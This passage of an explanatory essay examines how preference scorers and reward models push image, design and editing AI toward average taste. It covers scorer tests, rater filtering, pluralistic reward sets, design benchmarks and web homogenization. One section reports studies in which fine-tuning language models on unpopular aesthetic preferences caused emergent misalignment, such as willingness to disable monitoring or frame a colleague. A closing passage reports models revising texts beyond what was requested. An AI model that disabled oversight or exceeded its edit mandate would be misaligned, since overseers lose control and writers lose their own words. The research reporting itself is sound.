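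The researchers also tested the scorers. They gave each scorer a caption asking for an unattractive picture, along with one picture that matched it and one ordinary picture. HPSv3 scored the matching picture higher in only 38% of pairs. BLIP, which has had no preference training, did so in 97%, so the captions weren't too hard for a small model. The other preference scorers did better than HPSv3, with PickScore at 85% and HPSv2.1 at 57%.

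A useful baseline for these scores is a scorer that always picks the unattractive picture. Other figures in the paper suggest that it would have been right in about nine pairs out of ten or more. The answer key is also open to question, because the same Qwen model wrote the captions and decided which picture fitted them, though its ratings agreed well with people's (a kappa of 0.80, where 0 means chance and 1 means full agreement). GPT-5-Chat matched Qwen's choices in 85% of pairs, the same as PickScore, so some of PickScore's mistakes may be in pairs where either picture was a reasonable choice. HPSv3 scored too low for this to explain its result.

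HPSv3 also gives lower scores to photographs that are rough on purpose. Guo and colleagues used AI models to pick out 2,928 blurred, grainy or badly exposed pictures from a photography site, and generated a clean substitute for each from a caption that left out the rough style. They then used HPSv3 to score both pictures against a caption that included the rough style. The clean substitutes scored 5.9 points higher on average, and 13.2 points higher when the original looked like degraded film. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while polished AI pictures often score between 10 and 15.

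### The case for pleasing pictures

Developers can reasonably defend a default that pleases the majority on the grounds that it saves time. Most people who ask for a picture of a dog on a beach would consider unrequested blur a fault, and a developer can't ask each of them. One could also argue that many of these "styles" are just technical flaws that a good system should remove.

Guo and colleagues accept that a system may favour general preferences by default, but object when it does so against an explicit request. Of the qualities they tested, they think only lack of clarity might count as a technical flaw, and photographers use even that to convey motion or mood. They also argue that meeting unusual requests does not disadvantage other users, and cite Nano Banana and GPT-Image as systems that handle both common and unusual requests well.

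The reply is convincing for explicit requests. The theatre asked for a murky poster, and nobody else is worse off if it gets one. The researchers also argue that users will gradually adapt their taste to what the systems produce, which they call "reversed alignment". They link this to value capture, with the reward score in place of the step counter. Users may adapt in this way, but the experiments tested only models, so they don't show this.

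The theatre might instead ask for "a poster for a play about a breakdown" without specifying a style. A cheerful poster would be wrong, even though the theatre didn't ask for murk or blur. Guo and colleagues tested only captions that named the unusual quality, and requests that only imply it are probably harder to meet.

### Where the dissent goes

The way developers choose raters and votes may explain part of HPSv3's behaviour. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry test for raters. Applicants judged 20 pairs of pictures that professional artists had already judged, and had to match the artists on at least 16. An applicant who agrees with the artists 90% of the time has a 96% chance of passing. One who agrees 60% of the time, about as often as designers agree with each other on close pairs, has a 5% chance. The test keeps out people who click at random, but it can't distinguish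 them from people with unusual taste.

Between 9 and 19 raters then judged each pair, and only pairs with a confidence score of 95% or more went into training. In one example, eight of nine raters agreed and the pair scored 98%.

Suppose such a filter keeps a pair only if at least eight of nine raters agree. With the 60–40 split between the loud and quiet posters, a random group of nine will agree that strongly only 7% of the time, and 95% of those groups will prefer the loud poster. The filter therefore discards most 60–40 pairs and makes the rest look like 95–5.

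The raters' instructions matter too. Ma and colleagues told raters to weigh detail, artistry and other qualities, and warned them "do not only consider the text and image correlation". A scorer trained on those votes will sometimes prefer a more beautiful image to one that follows the prompt more closely. Similarly, *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that reward models favour attractive faces whatever the caption, and that the bias is weaker in ImageReward, whose instructions to raters put the least stress on personal or aesthetic preference.

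The source of the votes may also matter. According to Ma and colleagues' comparison of datasets, PickScore and the first HPS learned from choices made by users of image generators. They got 85% and 84% on the test with unattractive pictures, while the four scorers that relied mainly on recruited raters got between 38% and 76%. Users have more reason than recruited raters to care whether a picture matches the request. But six scorers are too few to prove that the source matters, and they differ in other ways.

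The filter may not have caused HPSv3's low score. Only about 650,000 of its 1.5 million training pairs came through the confidence filter, and some of the others record what Midjourney users chose for themselves. Settling this would require training the same scorer on unfiltered votes and repeating the test.

Averaging votes can remove dissent even without a filter. Taylor and colleagues traced most of the training pictures for the LAION predictor to a photography contest site, where each picture had about 210 votes. The researchers who first collected those votes noticed that the pictures people disagreed about most tended to be unconventional. The predictor learned only from each picture's average, so a photograph that everyone rated 5 would look the same to it as one that half the voters rated 2 and the other half rated 8.

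The predictor's other two sources had fewer than two ratings per picture on average, so they could show almost no disagreement between raters. In one of them, 50 volunteers supplied 87% of the ratings. LAION's founder said in a video that he used his own "subjective taste" to decide how to combine the three sources.

Taylor and colleagues ran the finished predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached the usual cut-off of 6.5, and almost all of those were paintings, prints and photographs by western or Japanese artists. No African, Islamic or Egyptian work reached it. This is probably partly because the predictor gives higher scores to flat pictures than to photographs of objects, since only one of 37,709 works of European sculpture and decorative art reached the cut-off. Whatever the reason, a developer who uses the cut-off will exclude the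 African carvings.

The pull also affects who appears in pictures. In LAION's collection, images whose captions mentioned women were more likely to pass the cut-off, and those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely to. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that when researchers optimized pictures of varied people for HPS or ImageReward scores, the people tended to become White.

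Even a complete and honest count of votes doesn't give one fixed average taste, because the result depends on which items people compared. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can change the scores. In the earlier example with three posters, the quiet photograph (B) won an average of 70% of the vote and the loud poster (A) won 60%. Suppose we add a slightly worse copy of A, which everyone ranks just below the original. A beats its copy every time, so its average rises to 73%. B loses to the copy, as it does to A, so its average falls to 60%. A now leads even though nobody's taste has changed. Image generators produce many near-copies, so this could easily happen in real data.

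### A test with paired requests

Anyone who can use an image generator can test it for this pull. Testers can't compare most commercial systems with an untuned version, but they can instead use a pair of requests that lean in opposite directions. The table gives some examples.

| Subject | Conventional request | Unconventional request | What to ask the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman at a bus stop | Smiling warmly | Visibly furious | What is she feeling? |
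| A running dog | Sharp in every detail | Too blurred to tell the breed | Can you tell the breed? |
| A kitchen | Bright and spotless | Dim and grimy | Would you call it clean? |
| A concert poster | Colours that go together | Colours that clash | Do the colours clash? |
| A birthday card | Plenty of empty space | Crammed to the edges | Is there room for a message? |

About 30 subjects are enough to reveal a strong pull. The system should make three pictures for each request, because results vary between attempts. The request counts as met if at least two have the requested quality. Raters shouldn't see the request or say which picture they like, since either could sway their answer. It also helps to have the system make a picture from the subject alone. If half the kitchens come out grimy when the prompt doesn't mention dirt, a grimy kitchen is weak evidence that the system followed a request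 for one.

The conventional requests serve as the baseline. A system that meets 15 of 30 requests in each column is bad at following instructions. One that meets 27 conventional requests and 19 unconventional ones probably has a pull towards pleasing pictures. A tester can check whether the gap is luck by looking only at the subjects where the system met one request and not the other. If there are ten such subjects and the system met the conventional request in nine of them, a fair coin would give a split at least that lopsided only about 2% of the time.

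With a small change, the procedure can also test a scorer or model judge. Testers use only the subjects for which people confirmed that each picture fits its request. They show the judge both pictures with the conventional request, then the same two with the unconventional one, and give it a point only if it picks correctly both times. Random guessing would earn a point on 25% of subjects. A judge that always picks the prettier picture would earn none. One that always picks the uglier picture would also earn none, although it would pass a test with only unconventional requests.

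The theatre may also want a third version of each request that implies the quality without naming it, such as "a woman who has just missed the last bus home". The results for this version will be less clear-cut, because people have to decide in advance what counts as a suitable picture. The same design works for music or prose, with requests for a tune that never resolves or a letter that offers no comfort.

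### Serving more than one taste

A developer who finds a pull towards average taste can split the preference score into several scores, as Ban and colleagues did with FLUX.2-dev, so that beauty can't make up for a failure to follow the request. A second score isn't always enough. DanceFlux's training also included a score for how well each picture matched its caption, but the model still failed on most of the unusual captions. Someone also has to decide how much each score counts when they conflict.

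Several scores don't necessarily represent several tastes. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes separate scores for matching the prompt, for beauty and for portraits. The portrait score rewards attractive faces, so it adds another average taste to the one in the beauty score.

Changes to the training method may also help. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) show that preference-trained image models produce similar faces, styles, layouts and tones for varied prompts. Their method kept more variety than the ones they compared it with, and people also liked its pictures more. But more variety in general doesn't guarantee that the theatre gets the murky poster it asked for.

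A more thorough remedy is to train several reward models that disagree with each other in the way people do. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call such a set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of items, the share of reward models that favour one item equals the share of people who do. They measure the error for a pair as

$$(\text{share of reward models for A} - \text{share of people for A})^2$$

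and average it over all pairs. Suppose again that 60 of 100 people prefer poster A. A single reward model has to rank one poster first, so if it picks A, its error is (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. Two models that disagree and count equally have an error of (0.5 − 0.6)², or 0.01. With five models, three for A and two for B, the error is zero. Training on a single Bradley-Terry score favours A, but in a calibrated set each reward model trains its own version of the system, so two of the five versions would learn to make posters like B.

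The set doesn't have to be large. If you choose *k* people at random and build one reward model to match each, the expected squared error on a pair that splits people 60–40 is 0.24/*k*. With 24 models it is 0.01, so the share of models preferring each option is typically off by about ten points. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues prove that the number of models needed grows only in proportion to one over the permitted error, however large the population is. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally very hard, so in practice they add one model at a time, each correcting the earlier ones' errors. In their experiments, the resulting set matched people's votes more closely than the best possible single reward model.

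Their method works without knowing who cast which vote, which protects privacy and saves effort but loses information about which tastes go together. Suppose 60% of people prefer loud posters and 60% prefer hand-lettering to type. These could be the same people, or as few as 20% of people might like both. A set of reward models can match both percentages and still include combinations of tastes that hardly anyone has. The method also treats every split vote as a difference in taste, even if everyone was just unsure.

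Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues also show how to remove outliers, meaning reward models whose judgments differ from the population's unusually often, while reducing the overall match only slightly. This makes sense if a model has learned to reward something that nearly everyone would find repellent. But people who love photocopied punk flyers may disagree with the population just as often, and removing their model would bring back the problem that the set of models was meant to solve.

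The developer then has to decide which version each user gets. Picking one at random in proportion to its weight maintains variety across many users but ignores who prefers which. Showing both posters would let everyone choose their favourite, though choosing would take a few seconds. The developer could also let people pick a version by its description, but this works only if they understand the description. All three options require the developer to train and store several systems instead of one.

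Controls for separate qualities are much easier for users to understand. Guo and colleagues describe AttriCtrl, a method that lets people adjust qualities such as brightness, detail and realism. The theatre could turn all three down without disputing anyone's idea of beauty. But such controls cover only the qualities the developer thought of, and there is no slider for making a scene look as if nobody in the room has slept.

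Guo and colleagues also mention small add-ons that adapt an image model to one person. The drawback is the time this takes the person. The 360 choices used to train a model on one designer's taste might take two hours to make, and they brought only a small gain. That effort is reasonable for a studio that makes thousands of screens a year, but not for a theatre that needs one poster.

### Variety between people and within one person

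Personalization can protect variety across a population. If the system learns who likes loud posters and who likes quiet ones, the town will have both kinds on its walls, and people in the minority will no longer have to accept what the majority prefers.

However, the 60–40 problem comes back within one person's record. Suppose a concert promoter has chosen loud posters six times out of ten. A system that always makes its best guess will offer her a loud one every time, and her four quiet choices will have no more effect than the forty people who were outvoted. Her next ten choices will then lean further towards loud posters, which is how the echo chamber Arielli warns of would form. Her own posters could end up all alike even if the town's posters as a whole become more varied.

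Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues keep their sets of reward models small, partly because they worry that extreme personalization would create echo chambers. A small set limits how narrowly a system can fit one person, but the system can still give that person the same version every time. Calibrating to the promoter's own record would address this more directly, by giving her quiet posters about four times in ten. It would be better still to give her one of each kind whenever the occasion doesn't determine which is suitable.

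That would preserve the variety she already has, but wouldn't introduce her to anything new. To do that, the system also needs to follow the sample specification's rule about showing her options that her record doesn't predict. Finding out whether people come to like such options or ignore them would require following the same people for months, with some receiving only suggestions based on their records.

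### When training on unpopular taste spills over

Teaching a language model an unusual taste can have side effects unrelated to taste. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on exchanges in which a user asked an open question about a subject such as music or architecture and the model stated an unpopular preference. None of the exchanges contained anything obviously harmful. Afterwards, on average, 15.9% of the model's answers to a standard set of questions on other subjects were misaligned, which can mean endorsing a harmful ideology or giving dangerous advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because the behaviour goes far beyond what the model learned in training.

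Woodruff got the idea from models that had become misaligned after training on lies or false medical claims. When he asked about their tastes, they tended to name unpopular things. To check whether unpopularity was the cause, he trained other copies on popular preferences, expressed just as strongly in the same contexts, and they gave notably fewer misaligned answers. Expressing the unpopular preferences more mildly, or explaining them at length, didn't remove the effect. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5-32B, a model from a different developer.

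Readers of the experiment suggested two explanations. The first is that a person who names a widely mocked band as a favorite with a smirk is probably trying to provoke, and a model that learns to imitate such a person may become provocative in general. If so, training on the same preferences expressed with embarrassment should do less harm. The second is that the model learned to give unpopular answers to everything, and many harmful opinions are unpopular. Testing this would require questions where the popular answer is the harmful one.

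The rate of 15.9% also depends on the model and on how researchers count misaligned answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, repeated the experiment on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and found that 5.88% of its coherent answers were misaligned. Training on harmless toilet humour gave 4.52%, so unusual data of any kind may weaken a model's safeguards. Woodruff's control doesn't rule this out, because popular preferences are also more familiar to the model. When Gupta and colleagues re-scored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

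Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found larger effects with different tests in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4.1 on the same kind of unpopular preferences and averaged four measures, including whether the model would disable monitoring or frame a colleague. The average rose from 0.03 to 0.49. Further training on ordinary material, such as correct medical advice or general knowledge, lowered it to between 0.05 and 0.08.

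Unusual taste and bad behaviour can also be separated during training. Tagade and colleagues told the model in its training prompt that it was a malicious assistant, to make it less likely to learn the unpopular answers as its normal character. They also mixed in examples of the model describing itself. The model learned the unpopular preferences with negligible misalignment.

These experiments trained older language models to profess unpopular tastes as their own. Drawing a murky poster at a theatre's request is a different task, and the results don't suggest that it is risky. The results matter more to developers who train separate language models for separate tastes. They should run the usual safety tests on each model, even one trained only to express an unpopular taste in music.

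## Checking design and architecture

Some aspects of a design's quality can be measured, and checking those first leaves less to argue about. If a program shows that the small print on a bar's poster for a folk trio is too faint to read, people don't have to debate that and can discuss whether the poster suits the trio.

### What a rule can check

Contrast between text and background is the clearest case. *AUV-Bench*, which tests models on web pages, includes a design guideline that its researchers wrote with three senior designers. They took its contrast rule from the international accessibility standard for web pages:

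$$\text{contrast} = \frac{L_{\text{lighter}} + 0.05}{L_{\text{darker}} + 0.05}$$

*L* is a colour's brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white, so black on white has a contrast of 1.05/0.05, or 21. A grey with a brightness of 0.3 on white has a contrast of 1.05/0.35, or 3. Large text needs a contrast of at least 3 and ordinary text at least 4.5, so this grey would do for the trio's name but not for the ticket price.

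The guideline contains many such rules. Lines should have at most 85 characters, figures in columns should line up on the right, and an application should use at most five type sizes. Sizes and gaps should be multiples of 8 pixels, though 4 and 12 are also allowed. About 60% of a page should be in a main colour, 30% in a secondary colour and 10% in an accent colour.

A program can check all of these, but they aren't equally important. Some people can't read faint text, whether or not they like how it looks. The 8-pixel grid mostly saves designers from making arbitrary decisions, and few readers would notice a gap of 14 pixels. The colour proportions are a matter of taste, even though they are given as percentages. The researchers also wrote the guideline for business software, so it would be a poor guide for designing a punk flyer. Somebody therefore has to decide, before running the checks,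 which failures block a design and which only produce a warning.

We can also partly check whether a design fits its brief. A program can confirm that the poster gives the day, the hour and the price, but people who go to folk nights have to judge whether it looks like a folk night worth going to.

### Generated designs against award winners

*DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image models can produce a good design when the brief leaves its appearance open. The test started from 100 posters that won a German, Austrian and Swiss poster prize, and 303 designs in 20 categories, such as packaging and books, that won in the ADC Annual Awards, an international design competition. A language model, gpt-6.1-sol, inferred a brief from each winning design, leaving out how it looked. One brief is for a poster for a swimming parade on Vienna's Danube Canal, and its only other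 details are that the parade is a collective swim and that swimmers need a ticket.

Six image models each made one picture per brief. The same gpt-6.1-sol then scored every picture and every winner separately, without information about who had made it. It gave marks for five qualities, and the researchers combined the marks into a score out of 100. Originality counted for 30%, expression of the theme and aesthetic expression for 20% each, and visual organisation and completion for 15% each. The table shows how far each model scored above or below the winners.

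| Image model | Posters: overall | Posters: originality | Posters: organisation | ADC: overall | ADC: originality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtArk | +1.4 | −5.8 | +12.8 | +0.4 | −4.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | −2.4 | −13.6 | +11.1 | −0.6 | −6.2 |
| Nano Banana Pro | −3.1 | −11.8 | +7.5 | −3.3 | −7.9 |
| GPT-Image-2 | −3.2 | −14.3 | +10.1 | −0.9 | −6.9 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Flare | −3.6 | −15.7 | +12.0 | −2.2 | −9.5 |
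| Seedream 5.0 Pro | −5.8 | −15.4 | +5.8 | −7.8 | −15.0 |

All six models scored below the winners on originality in both sets, and only ArtArk beat the winners overall. On posters, ArtArk would be behind the winners without the 1.9 points (15% of 12.8) that visual organisation contributes.

Surprisingly, even the weakest model's posters scored higher than prize-winning ones on organisation. Image models may really produce tidier posters than these designers do. But the prize also goes to experimental posters, and the judge may have marked them down for being untidy on purpose, despite instructions to accept deliberate roughness. The model judge gave the winning poster for the Vienna swim 67 points, fewer than any of the six generated ones, although the prize jury had chosen it as one of the year's hundred best.

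ArtArk also loses its lead if originality is weighted above 43.3% on posters or 35.7% on the ADC tasks, and a client who mainly wants to stand out might well weight it higher. The lead on the ADC tasks is thin even without that change, because ArtArk scored above the winner on 148 tasks and below it on 141. A set of 289 fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly about seven times in ten.

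The models did best in interactive design, where five of the six beat the winners by 7 to 10 points, though on only four tasks. All six fell short of the winners in packaging, lettering, illustration and magazine design. A single picture shows least of an interactive work because it can't show how the work responds to people. The researchers also represented each winner with the first picture on its award page, which might be a detail or a frame from a film, whereas the models were told to produce one finished image.

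The researchers who tested ArtArk may also have built it, which is another reason to have its result checked independently. They keep their code in a GitHub account named ArtArk-AI, and their paper calls GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst the strongest "baseline", a word researchers normally use for systems they compare with their own. The paper doesn't say who makes ArtArk and has no conflict-of-interest statement. This doesn't prove that the researchers built ArtArk, but it is prudent to treat the score as if a developer had reported it about its own product. ArtArk beats the winner in all eight tasks that the paper discusses individually, but in only about half of all the ADC tasks.

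The originality gap is more believable because it counts against ArtArk too, but it depends on one judge. Leaving out the makers' names doesn't hide a typical AI look, and the judge may have marked that look down.

A single model judge can apply the same written criteria to 2,821 pictures, which few panels of designers would agree to do, and show where six systems differ on those criteria. Its scores don't establish whether designers or the public would agree, and Chen and colleagues didn't compare them with anyone else's. The same model also wrote the briefs, so if it misread a poster, the mistake could affect both the brief and the scores. Having five designers compare fifty of the pairs would be a valuable check on the scores.

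### Scoring a page, finding its faults and fixing them

*AUV-Bench* compares models' ratings of web pages with designers' ratings. The researchers recruited 51 designers and dropped seven who had given everything the same extreme score. Three designers rated each of 1,395 pages from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as colour, layout and how well the pictures fit the text. Seven leading models rated the same pages, and their rank correlations with the designers' average ranged from 0.50 to 0.57, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order.

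The researchers call this moderate agreement, but a designer might do no better. About 37% of the variation in one designer's ratings reflects differences between the pages, and the rest comes from the designer. For the average of three designers, the figure is 64%. A further designer's ratings should therefore correlate with that average at roughly

$$\sqrt{0.37 \times 0.64} \approx 0.49$$

These models are about as useful as one more designer for roughly ranking pages by quality. Their scores are less reliable, since they differed from the designers' average by 0.8 to 1.25 points on a five-point scale.

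They did much worse at finding faults. The researchers damaged 660 pages in known ways, for example by breaking the alignment or using clashing type. A model saw each original beside its damaged version and had to say which was damaged, which of five kinds of fault it had, and where. A diagnosis counted as exact only if all three answers were right. The model then received the damaged page's code and its own diagnosis, and tried to repair the page without changing anything else.

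| Model | Picked the damaged page | Exact diagnosis | Successful repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91% | 24.7% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88% | 19.4% | 66% |
| Kimi-K3 | 84% | 15.2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.6 | 81% | 2.9% | 70% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 80% | 4.1% | 45% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 80% | 9.4% | 55% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 61% | 0.9% | 34% |

Guessing would pick the damaged page half the time. The exact diagnosis is a strict test, because a model fails if it names the right fault but draws a loose box around it. Still, the low scores fit the results of An and colleagues, who found clear gaps in models' ability to assess graphic design.

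Grok 4.6 repaired 70% of the pages but correctly diagnosed hardly any. Across the seven models, the link between naming the faults correctly and repairing the page ranged from 0.07 to 0.44, where 1 would mean that they always went together. One reason is that a model can find some faults in the code without looking at the page. Without a picture of the page, Qwen3.7-Plus repaired 33% instead of 34%, and Kimi-K3 repaired 54% instead of 57%. Qwen3.8-Max fell from 55% to 25%, so it depended much more on the picture.

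The researchers tested three models with and without a correct diagnosis, and having one raised their repair rates by 9 to 24 points. A wrong diagnosis could lower the rate, and Kimi-K3's fell by 17.5 points. Someone using a model to tidy a page should therefore confirm the fault before asking for the repair, and run the rule checks again afterwards.

Overall scores are poor at detecting this kind of damage. Qwen3.7-Plus gave the damaged page the same overall score as the original in 83.5% of cases, and Qwen3.8-Max did so in 86.4%. This is partly reasonable, since a small fault needn't lower a page's score from 4 to 3. But a team that checks only the average score could miss many small faults.

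The models also built pages from written requirements. A model judge, which the researchers had adjusted to match designers' ratings, scored the top seven models between 2.78 and 3.18 out of 5. In the scoring guide, a 3 means generally acceptable with several noticeable problems. Kimi-K3 won 79.5% of its comparisons with other models but averaged only 3.18, so a high ranking doesn't mean that a model's pages are good.

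### Layouts converged before generative AI

Websites already looked alike before AI began building them, which people who complain that AI-built sites look alike sometimes forget. In *Investigating the Homogenization of Web Design*, Goree, Crandall and colleagues (2021) studied 227,802 images of 10,482 sites from 2003 to 2019. To compare layouts, they divided each page into nested boxes and measured how much work it would take to turn one page's boxes into another's. They compared the pages' mixes of colours in the same way.

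The websites of 100 large companies grew more varied until about 2007 and then more alike. The average distance between layouts fell by 44% from 2010 to 2019, and the average distance between colours fell by 32% from 2008 to 2019. Layouts also converged in separate samples of popular sites and award-nominated sites, but colours didn't. The sites were mostly American and in English, so the figures may not hold elsewhere.

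The main suspected cause is shared libraries, the ready-made code that developers build pages from. More and more sites used the same libraries over the period, even as the pages' own code became less similar. Similarity in libraries and in looks rose together, with a correlation of 0.77. That alone is weak evidence, because two things that both rise over time often correlate. However, pairs of sites that both used a library called Bootstrap also had more similar layouts than other pairs. One of the eleven designers Goree and colleagues interviewed described an influx of software engineers who relied too much on default settings because they had little design experience.

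Some of this convergence was useful, because people find their way around a new online shop more easily when the basket is where they expect it. In *The Default Is Not a Design Decision*, the designer hipuku (2026) accepts that argument for the elements that show people what they can click, but objects to extending it to the mood, type and colour of every product. hipuku says that Apple's and Google's guidelines and shared component libraries had already narrowed software design before AI tools arrived.

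The same essay describes an AI feature that the design company Figma withdrew in 2024 after it repeatedly produced near-copies of Apple's weather app. Figma blamed the ready-made components it had supplied to the feature, not the model's training data. Anyone who wants less generic results should therefore check the components as well as the model.

### What AI-built sites have in common

The most direct count comes from a 2026 post on a developer's blog, adriankrebs.ch. *Scoring Show HN submissions for AI design patterns* checked 1,590 sites that people had presented on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, for 16 features that designers associate with AI, such as purple accents, centred headlines in a plain typeface, and cards with a coloured edge. Of the sites, 22% had four or more features, 32% had two or three, and 46% had one or none. The checks applied fixed rules to the code, with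 an estimated 5–10% false positives.

In an earlier run on about 500 sites, adriankrebs.ch's *design slop report* found centred headlines in a plain typeface on 23.5% of them and a grid of identical cards with icons on 20.1%. Neither count includes sites from before AI tools, so the counts can't show that sameness has grown. Many template sites from 2018 would have had the same centred headline. The features also don't prove that AI built a given site.

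*Design Theater* (2026) compared 120 interfaces that five AI tools had made for 24 tasks. Given the same prompt, the tools produced similar layouts and a similar general look, but colours varied more. Popular sites showed a similar pattern before 2019, when their layouts converged but their colours didn't. Switching to another tool may therefore change a page's colours more than its structure.

A developer can do more about pages looking alike than a user can by switching tools. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) reports that pages built from a prompt alone tend to look alike. Adding a structured set of choices for each page to follow made the pages more varied in appearance and structure for every model tested. A model judge measured variety by repeatedly picking the page least like the others, so the result doesn't guarantee that the more varied pages are good.

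Banning a cliché works less well if the model replaces it with another. The prompt in *WebViSE* (2026), a system for generating websites, warns against replacing a dark or neon default with beige, cream or another "safe" palette. A check for purple gradients would miss a new beige default. Comparing a batch of recent pages is better because it shows what they share.

Defaults can also override local taste. In *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) give an example in which models produced a sparse layout and cited Japanese preference as the reason, although Japanese web design tends to favour dense information. The paper analyses risks and doesn't measure how often this happens. Of the six tools they tried that build websites from plain requests, only Replit prompted users for more detail when a request was too short. They recommend "productive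 friction", in which a tool prompts users to check its assumptions and shows them alternatives before it finishes the page.

### Why a building differs from a poster

Unlike a bar's concert poster, a facade stays up for decades in front of people who didn't choose it, so the client's satisfaction is weak evidence of what most of the people affected think of it.

A picture is also weaker evidence about a building than about a poster, because a poster on a screen is nearly the finished product. A picture of a facade doesn't show how the wall feels from a metre away, how rain affects it, or how it looks in dim winter light. An image model can also leave out drainpipes, vents and meter boxes, and the facade it draws doesn't have to fit a budget.

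This makes one result from Chen and colleagues less impressive than it looks. Five of the six image models outscored the winners by 1.8 to 4.3 points on the 14 tasks in the architecture category, which includes interiors and other spaces. The judge saw one still picture of each work, so the result shows that the models make attractive pictures of spaces, but not whether anyone would want to live in or opposite those spaces.

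A generator's regional habits also matter more for buildings, because a building is part of a street. The scorer that rated Paris streets above Picassos and the sparse Japanese web pages give some reason for concern, but neither shows what a current system would design for Lagos. A housing developer can test this in an afternoon by requesting the same four-storey block of flats in Bergen, Lagos, Kyoto and Marrakesh, five times each, then removing the labels and asking people who know the cities to sort the pictures. Guessing would put 25% in the right city, so a result near that means the system draws much the same block everywhere.

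A perfect result isn't necessarily good either, since people could sort every picture correctly by relying on clichés, such as a temple roof on every block in Kyoto. It helps to ask people from each city whether the building could stand on an ordinary street there. The developer can also request the block without naming a city and ask which city it most resembles, to see which city's style the system defaults to.

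Architects may admire a facade that residents find bleak, so a fair test asks both groups and records their answers separately. Training makes architects better judges of proportion and of how materials age, but residents know what it is like to live on that street.

### One facade, from brief to decision

Suppose a housing association plans 24 flats on the site of an old garage. Ruth Hallam, its architect, has settled the floor plans and wants help with the front. Her brief first lists what is fixed: four storeys, the position of every window the plan requires, a budget per square metre, and space for bins and bicycles. Material, colour, roofline and window depth are open. She adds photographs of both sides of the street and leaves out words like "attractive" and "contemporary", which would prompt the system to use its default style.

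Her first request produces twenty pictures, fourteen of which show white walls with timber slats. So she picks six combinations of material and roofline herself and asks for one facade for each. This takes her ten minutes and produces six distinctly different designs.

The next checks, which need no taste, are whether the windows match the plan, whether the association can afford the wall, and whether a visitor can find the entrance and read the house number from across the road. A model can count the windows first, but Hallam checks its count against the drawings. One design has a large window where the plan has a lift shaft, and another costs a third too much. An engineer checks fire safety, because it isn't a matter of taste.

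Hallam redraws the remaining four designs to scale, with drainpipes and vents. She shows each one under the same grey sky from across the street, from the front door and from a neighbour's window, then again as it would look after twenty years of weathering. Otherwise, people might vote for a design because its picture has the best sunset.

The panel has 30 people who live within sight of the plot and 30 from the association's waiting list. Each person names a favourite and marks any design they would mind seeing every day. Five architects from outside the project choose separately. The results are invented but show a likely kind of conflict.

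| Design | Neighbours' favourite | Waiting list's favourite | Would mind it daily (of 60) | Architects' favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red brick, deep windows | 13 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Pale brick, arched ground floor | 7 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Dark metal, irregular windows | 7 | 16 | 26 | 4 |
| White render, timber slats | 3 | 2 | 14 | 0 |

Of the 60 people, 23 chose the metal design first, more than chose any other, and the architects like it. That would be a good reason to choose it for a poster, but people can't avoid a building, and 26 of them would mind seeing this one every day. The red brick was the first choice of 20 people, and only five object to it.

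People who dislike a design shouldn't be able to veto it, but their objections should count. Counting dislikes could lead to dull streets, since the safest front is the one that nobody notices. First reactions to a building can also change. Parisian artists signed a protest against the Eiffel Tower while it was going up, and it later came to be widely admired. A panel that sees pictures for an evening can't say what it will think in ten years. The objections still matter because most disliked buildings don't come to be admired in this way.

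Hallam asks the 26 for their reasons. Nineteen object to the dark metal, and only four mention the windows. She has the system draw the irregular windows in red brick and checks the result against the plan and the budget. She then shows it beside the original red-brick design to 40 people who weren't on the first panel, so they have no earlier choice to defend. They prefer the new version by 23 to 17, and few in either group would mind the other design.

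Forty tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 43% of the time, so the vote doesn't settle which design is better. It does show that most people who would live with the designs find both acceptable, so Hallam can now use her own judgment. She has the builder put up a two-metre sample of each wall on the plot for a month, and finds that the irregular windows look restless from the pavement but good from across the road. She chooses them because most people will see the building from across the road.

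She writes half a page explaining why she chose this front, which objections she overruled and what part the AI system played. The association posts it on the site fence with her name and a phone number.

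## Checking edited text

Unlike a new facade, an edited text can be compared with an original, and a program can mark every word that differs. It is harder to decide whether the system had permission to make those changes, because "edit this" can mean several jobs that leave very different amounts of aesthetic judgment to the system.

### Correction, revision and rewriting

Correcting a text means fixing its mistakes and leaving everything else alone. Someone who asks an AI to do this delegates little aesthetic judgment beyond deciding what counts as a mistake. For example, "We was late again" is an error in a job application but may be worth keeping in a memoir.

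Revision for quality also changes sentences that have nothing wrong with them. An editor who cuts a repeated word or moves a joke to the end of a paragraph makes decisions about rhythm, emphasis and order, but still works with the writer's words. An editor who rewrites the text also chooses the wording, which affects how formal, confident or warm the writer seems. The facts and opinions still come from the writer, but the rewrite may change or omit some of them.

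Models asked to correct a text also tend to revise it, which researchers call overcorrection. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) reports that researchers noticed this early and first tried to limit it by adjusting the wording of the request. In *CLFEC* (2026), a test of correcting professional Chinese prose, models made more style changes when the text had fewer errors, and justified them with vague reasons such as "more formal". Careful writers may therefore get more unnecessary changes than others.

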